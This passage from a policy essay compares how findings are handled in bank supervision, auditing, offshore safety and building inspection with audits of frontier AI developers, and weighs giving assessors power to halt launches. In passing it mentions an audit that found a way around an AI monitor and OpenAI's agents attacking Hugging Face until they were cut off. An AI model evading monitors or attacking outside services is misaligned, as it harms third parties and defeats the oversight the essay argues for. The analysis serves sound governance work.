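Critics think the review overstated how soft supervision had become. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* calls the review's conclusions about the change in stance "nebulous" and cites earlier Inspector General reports that also found supervisors acting late. If supervisors were slow before the shift in policy, the shift cannot be the whole explanation. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* objects to blaming the looser rules for midsize banks that followed a 2018 law, and points to inflation and the Fed's interest-rate rises.

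Barr also had a stake in the review's findings. KQED reports that he had taken over in July 2022 from Randal Quarles, who oversaw the changes that the review criticised. The review took less than seven weeks, and according to its preface, longer work could reach different conclusions.

The critics fairly question the cause, since a change of culture is hard to prove from interviews. But they have not shown that supervisors acted in time, and the Inspector General, whose conclusions were independent of Barr, also found that supervisors acted late.

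| Question | Section 10A | The PCAOB's twelve-month rule | Bank examination before 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the finding? | Management and the audit committee, then the board and the SEC. | The audit firm. The PCAOB already has it. | The bank. The regulator already has it. |
| Who must answer it, and by when? | The board, within one business day of the auditor's report. | The firm, within 12 months. | The bank, by a date that depends on the finding. |
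| Who may refuse, and on what grounds? | The company may dispute the finding but can't keep the report from the SEC. | The firm may refuse, at the price of publication, or ask the SEC for a review. | The bank may appeal. If it simply delays, supervisors decide whether to escalate. |
| Who can stop the activity? | The company, or a court at the SEC's request. | The PCAOB, through separate disciplinary proceedings. | The regulator, by order. |
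| Who checks the repair? | The auditor, and the SEC if it investigates. | The PCAOB. | Examiners. |
| Who outside learns of it? | Usually nobody, unless the SEC takes action. | The public, if the repair fails. | Usually nobody, unless there is a formal order. |

### Fewer findings, with a higher threshold

In October 2025 two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed to limit matters requiring attention. Under the proposal, examiners could issue one only for a breach of banking law or a practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. They could mention lesser concerns as observations, which a bank would be free to ignore. In November the Fed published similar principles for its own examiners and told them that, where a bank's internal audit is sound, they should rely on its internal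 auditors to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem.

The regulators' reason was that examiners had spent too much time on policies, procedures and paperwork, and too little on financial risk. The case of Silicon Valley Bank gives this some support. The bank had 31 open findings, and examiners issued the one about modelling interest-rate risk less than four months before the bank failed. A bank with only a few findings would be less likely to overlook the most important one.

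Barr, who was still on the Fed's board, warned that the changes would make it harder for examiners to act before a problem became serious. A higher threshold requires more evidence, and his review had found that waiting for evidence was one cause of delay. In November 2021 Silicon Valley Bank was profitable and its depositors were staying. Its managers could have argued that weak liquidity planning was a paperwork problem, and under the new threshold an examiner would have had to show why it was likely to cause material harm.

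## How the arrangements compare, and whether assessors should be able to stop work

Bank examiners who find a serious weakness can ask their own employer to issue an order. Most other assessors can only report, and the rules for what happens next differ widely between industries. The table covers fourteen arrangements, starting with six for AI.

| Arrangement | Who receives the finding? | Who must answer it, and by when? | Who may refuse? | Who can stop the activity? | Who checks the repair? | Who outside learns of it? |
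|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2026 visits | The developer | Nobody | The developer, without reasons | The developer | The developer | The public, after redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI, then the public | Nobody | OpenAI, without reasons | OpenAI | Apollo, for four months and within its scope | The public, after redactions |
| OpenAI's own rules | The Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI, if safeguards seem to be failing; no deadline | The chief executive or his designee | The chief executive or his designee, and the board | The Safety Advisory Group | The public, for major launches |
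| Anthropic's own rules | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody | The same two people | The same two, and sometimes the board and the trust | Anthropic | The public, after redactions |
| EU AI Act and Code | The AI Office | The developer, if the Commission requests a measure | The developer, at the risk of a fine | The developer; the Commission can request withdrawal | The AI Office, if it chooses | Perhaps only the AI Office |
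| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer, then two state bodies | Nobody | The developer, within the law | The developer | The next annual auditor, in part | The public, after redactions |
| New York hiring tools | The employer | Nobody | The employer, without reasons | The employer | Nobody | The public, if the employer posts the audit |
| EU online platforms | The platform, then the Commission | The platform, within a month | The platform, with published reasons | The platform | The next auditor, indirectly | The public |
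| Offshore installations | The operator and the regulator | The operator, by revising its safety case | The operator, if the regulator still accepts the case | The operator and the regulator | Verifiers and inspectors | The regulator |
| Champlain Towers South | The association, and the town by chance | Nobody | The owners, without reasons | The town | The association's engineer and the town | Possibly nobody |
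| Bangladesh Accord | The factory, workers, brands and unions | The factory, by the dates in its repair plan | The factory, at the price of its orders | The government | The Accord's engineers | The public |
| Section 10A | Management and the audit committee, then the board and the SEC | The board, within one business day | The company can dispute the finding but not hide it from the SEC | The company, or a court | The auditor | The SEC |
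| PCAOB criticisms | The audit firm | The firm, within 12 months | The firm, at the price of publication | The PCAOB | The PCAOB | The public, if the repair fails |
| Bank examination before 2025 | The bank and its regulator | The bank, by a date that varies | The bank can appeal | The regulator | Examiners | Usually nobody |

### Where findings stop

None of the six AI arrangements sets a fixed deadline for anyone to answer an assessor. Four of the other eight do, and in a fifth, bank examination, the deadline depends on the finding.

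Some findings reach people who can't act on them. An employer in New York receives the audit of a hiring tool that only the vendor can retrain. The workers at Rana Plaza had seen the cracks in the building but couldn't stay outside without risking a month's pay.

In more of the cases, somebody had the authority to act and didn't use it. Surfside's officials could have demanded repairs within 150 days, the Federal Reserve could have issued an order against Silicon Valley Bank, and Occidental's managers could have fitted seabed valves without anyone's permission. The reasons were, respectively, a mistaken impression, a reluctance to burden banks, and disbelief. Giving authority to more people would not have solved any of these problems, though a deadline might have forced a decision.

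Repairs often go unchecked. The public has only OpenAI's word that it patched the flaws METR and Redwood found last summer, and the auditor of X did not examine what the platform had promised after its first audit. The Accord's engineers and the PCAOB's inspectors did check, and operators that had not made the repairs were penalized. Operators eventually made most of the repairs the engineers and inspectors wanted, which is some evidence that combining checks with penalties works.

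No private assessor in the table can halt the work. Bank examiners and offshore inspectors rely on a regulator's powers. Even the Accord's engineers had to ask a government panel to close a building.

### The case for a power to stop work

The main argument for changing this is that the operator pays for a delay while other people bear much of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a launch to fix a weakness would cost a developer $100 million, and that launching without the fix carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so the delay is worth its cost. But the developer can't lose more than it owns. If it owns $20 billion, its expected loss is only $20 million, and a company that considers only its own money will launch.

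In banking, the harm does spread. Tarullo (2026), in a Harvard Law School paper, recalls that after the first failures of March 2023, fears for other midsize banks led the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer to take extraordinary measures over a weekend.

Advice is also easy to put off. The factories at Rana Plaza opened the morning after an engineer had advised keeping the building empty. If the engineer's decision had been binding, the owner would have had to get it overturned before anyone went back in. But an owner who knows that an engineer can close his building has a reason to choose one who is unlikely to do so.

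### What the power would do to the assessor

Like that owner, AI developers mostly choose whom to admit. OpenAI negotiated a list of approved employees with assessors who can do nothing worse than publish. It would presumably have offered less to assessors who could halt a training run. As long as access is voluntary, this objection is close to decisive.

The power to stop work would also compromise the assessor's later work. An assessor that stops a launch has to say when the launch may go ahead, so at the next assessment it would be judging its own decision. Internal auditors avoid this by leaving such decisions to management.

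The power to stop work could also increase assessors' liability. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors have far less capital than developers and may rationally decline to examine the riskiest systems for fear of being sued over an honest result. They roughly estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $385 million a week. If a week's halt cost it a tenth of that, it could sue over a loss more than 60 times the assessor's fee. People harmed by a launch that the assessor had failed to stop might also sue.

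Finally, an assessor sees only part of the operation. Apollo, for example, is testing four claims about particular models, and may not know that the run it wants to stop is producing a safer replacement for a model already in use. Its incentives would also be lopsided, because people would blame it for a disaster it allowed, but a needless delay would not hurt it. In the example above, a cautious assessor would still say no if the possible damage were $50 billion, even though the expected damage would be $50 million and launching would be the better choice.

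A short emergency power would avoid many of these problems. An assessor with evidence of ongoing serious harm could halt the activity for, say, 72 hours. The halt would then lapse unless the board or a regulator extended it. OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face until Hugging Face cut them off, so an on-site assessor with this power might have ended the attack sooner, if the assessor had noticed it. But the power would do little about a structural weakness that hasn't yet hurt anyone, such as the unmonitored cluster in the invented company.

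### Four levels of assurance

How much should depend on a finding is partly a matter of how sure the assessor can be. In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- **AAL-1, limited assurance.** Auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They can query several versions of it and see some internal information, but take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find glaring gaps.
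- **AAL-2, moderate assurance.** Over several months, auditors interview staff, read internal safety documents and repeat some of the company's own tests. They can catch negligence and selective reporting, but probably not a hidden training run.
- **AAL-3, high assurance.** For several years, auditors have full access to all models and may examine any system or decision. Somebody other than the developer pays. They should catch most concealment.
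- **AAL-4, very high assurance.** Several independent teams work continuously, with unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware itself. The aim is to detect deliberate deception by a well-resourced company, with enough confidence to verify a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million a year. In January they considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best. Apollo's four months at OpenAI match AAL-2 in length and in much of the technical access, but AAL-2 also covers the company's wider practices, such as how it decides on releases.

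The levels matter more when an audit finds no weakness than when it finds one. If a three-week audit finds no way around a monitor, that is weak evidence that none exists, because a longer audit might find one. David Rein found a way around a monitor in a three-week audit at Anthropic, which was enough to show that it could be evaded. A manager can't fairly dismiss a demonstrated weakness because the audit was short, but can still argue about how much it matters.

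Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor recommend remedies after an adverse finding. The company could correct factual errors and have its objections recorded, and disputes could go to arbitration. The company might also repair the weakness before publication, as audit firms can under the PCAOB's twelve-month rule. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it could not see.

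None of the eight recommendations from Brundage and colleagues would let an auditor stop work or require a developer to adopt a remedy. Pressure on developers would come from insurers, customers and governments that prefer audited models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this pressure has limits, since some developers sell little to businesses and others may see an advantage in cutting corners. They discuss making audits compulsory but do not settle on a scheme.

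### Between advice and a veto

Several of the arrangements in the table put more pressure on the operator without handing the decision to the assessor.

A **published reply** is the least burdensome arrangement. It makes a refusal visible and gives the next assessor a record to check. Online platforms publish one every year, but an AI developer would sometimes have to describe a security hole that it had not yet fixed. In that case, it could send the full reply to a regulator and publish the details after the fix. A reply has little effect if nobody reads it, and the operator can still refuse for poor reasons.

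**Deadlines** help keep audits from going unanswered, but they have to fit the activity. An AI developer given the same one month as the platforms could launch before its reply was due, so the reply should probably be due before the next launch or within 30 days, whichever comes first.

Under **automatic escalation**, a finding goes to the board once a deadline has passed, and then to a regulator, without anyone having to decide to send it. The assessor therefore doesn't have to choose between keeping a client and raising a warning. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) also starts from the gap between discovering a risk and acting on it, and proposes an early warning and response system for AI modelled on bank regulation since 2008. Mehta adds that reviewing models one at a time can miss a risk that builds up across the sector, as might happen if several developers relied on the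 same flawed monitor.

Escalation needs a threshold for seriousness, or trivial findings will distract from important ones. Developers will then press assessors to grade findings just below that threshold. Escalation also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a finding. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its regulator had all 31 findings from the start.

The strongest of these options is for **a regulator to decide on the assessor's evidence**. The assessor doesn't have to judge its own order, and the regulator's legal powers make it harder to sue or shut out. The effect of a delay depends on whether the operator can carry on in the meantime. An offshore installation can't start until the regulator accepts its safety case, so the operator bears the burden of waiting, whereas under the EU's AI Act a developer carries on until the Commission acts, which leaves everyone else bearing the risk.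 Making every AI launch wait for permission would be slow, but the rule could apply only where an assessor has reported a serious weakness and the developer has not fixed it.

In the invented company, the head of safety would have five working days to reply to the finding about the second cluster. If she did not, the board's safety committee would have to meet before the launch. If the committee chose to launch anyway, it would sign a risk acceptance and send it to the regulator, which could object before the launch date. The company might still launch with a fifth of its agents unmonitored, but only after several people had decided that it should.

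### A board to oversee the auditors

These procedures depend on the assessor being competent and honest. Brundage and colleagues propose that a nonprofit body like the PCAOB check this, acting as an "auditor of auditors". It would set standards, accredit auditors, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and would have reason to investigate if the second auditor found serious weaknesses that the first had missed.

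The body would need to pay enough to compete for technical staff. The government would give final approval to its standards. To prevent capture, Brundage and colleagues want many of its directors to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and suggest that several governments appoint them. Sharing appointments seems wise, given that the SEC was able to replace almost all of the PCAOB's board.

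Such a body would make findings more credible but could not make a developer act on them. A self-regulatory organisation could, because its rules would bind developers. The American model is FINRA, through which the securities industry regulates brokers under the SEC's supervision. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that in July the White House was reviewing a plan for a similar AI agency that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. Industry leaders had complained that the government's moves to slow releases were ad hoc. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, so the government could already interrupt a deployment without an audit.

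Lawfare explains that such an organisation enforces its rules directly, and that a member can appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect the industry to capture the organisation or the rules to stifle innovation, and Lawfare proposes designing the organisation's governance carefully in response. Appeals would help compensate for an assessor's partial view, since somebody else could correct a mistaken halt. They would also take time, so the rules would have to specify whether a halt stays in force during an appeal.

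One body can write the rules and another can enforce them. Legal Theory Blog's *Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of five supervisory regimes in which Victor Frimpong separates the two roles. For example, an industry body could draft technical standards while a public agency decides whether to stop a launch.

### Supervisors inside the companies

Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two professors at the Wharton School, argued in the Wall Street Journal in May that bank supervision is the best model for overseeing the most advanced AI developers. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, quotes their main points. They describe banks as too complex to govern by legislation alone and "too dynamic for one-time approval". Examiners often work inside a bank and see information it could never safely publish. An AI supervisor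 could work similarly and be funded by industry fees. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily politics.

The advantage is that the people who find a weakness would work for a body that could order a repair. The developer could not choose them, restrict whom they talked to or decline to invite them back. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article on GovAI's website, argues at greater length for supervisors who can gather information and have wide discretion in using it. It acknowledges that supervisors sometimes face little accountability, but says they often use their power effectively.

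A Plebe's Site objects that government staff might leak AI secrets or lose them to Chinese spies, and that bank examiners did not prevent the failures of 2023. The security worry is reasonable, but developers can reduce the risk. CNA reports that when METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI staff accompanied the reviewers, who used company devices that never left the premises. The bank failures are a more serious objection, because supervisors of AI who had the same discretion could be as slow to use their powers as Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were.

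Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook who also favours the bank model, concedes this point in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*. He writes that bank supervisors have sometimes identified dangers without acting effectively, and that the companies they oversee can pressure them. He would move lead examiners to a different company every three years, compared with one bank regulator's limit of five. He also proposes stress tests in which a developer must prove, in a scenario it has not seen before, that its staff can override a system or shut it down.

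Rotating examiners helps keep them from becoming too friendly with a company, but a new examiner can also hesitate to act. A bank-style supervisor for AI would probably also need rules that limit its discretion, such as a deadline by which it must either issue an order or record why it has not.

### Where the comparisons weaken

An AI system can change in an afternoon, whereas concrete corrodes over years. Brundage and colleagues point out that giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter can alter its risks even if the model stays the same. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and CNA reports that OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring during the assessment. Their description was three months old when they published it on 22 October, so a halt based on it might have been unnecessary, and a clean result might have been wrong.

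Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. They would have auditors review governance once or twice a year, major events as they happen, and the fastest-changing parts continuously. But there is no agreed threshold for how large a change must be before an auditor has to look again. It needs to be high enough that the developer can hold a valid audit, but low enough that the audit still describes the current system.

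Assessors in other fields can also point to agreed standards. NIST could report that parts of the deck at Champlain Towers had less than half the strength the building code required. An AI assessor who wants to stop a launch often has only the developer's own policy to cite, and the developer can rewrite it. Without an agreed standard, the developer could challenge even a regulator's decision as arbitrary.

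AI assessors are small, too. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to the summer review, according to CNA. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An assessor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and few such developers exist. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that assessors could take other work. Public funding would solve the problem more fully.

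It is also hard to tell whether AI work has stopped, whereas anyone can see whether a factory is open or a block of flats is empty. OpenAI restarted its frontier training on 1 October and told the public more than three weeks later. To enforce a halt, an assessor or regulator would need reliable records of what the developer's computers were doing. Brundage and colleagues count such continuous tracking among the methods for AAL-3, which they thought might be ready in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.
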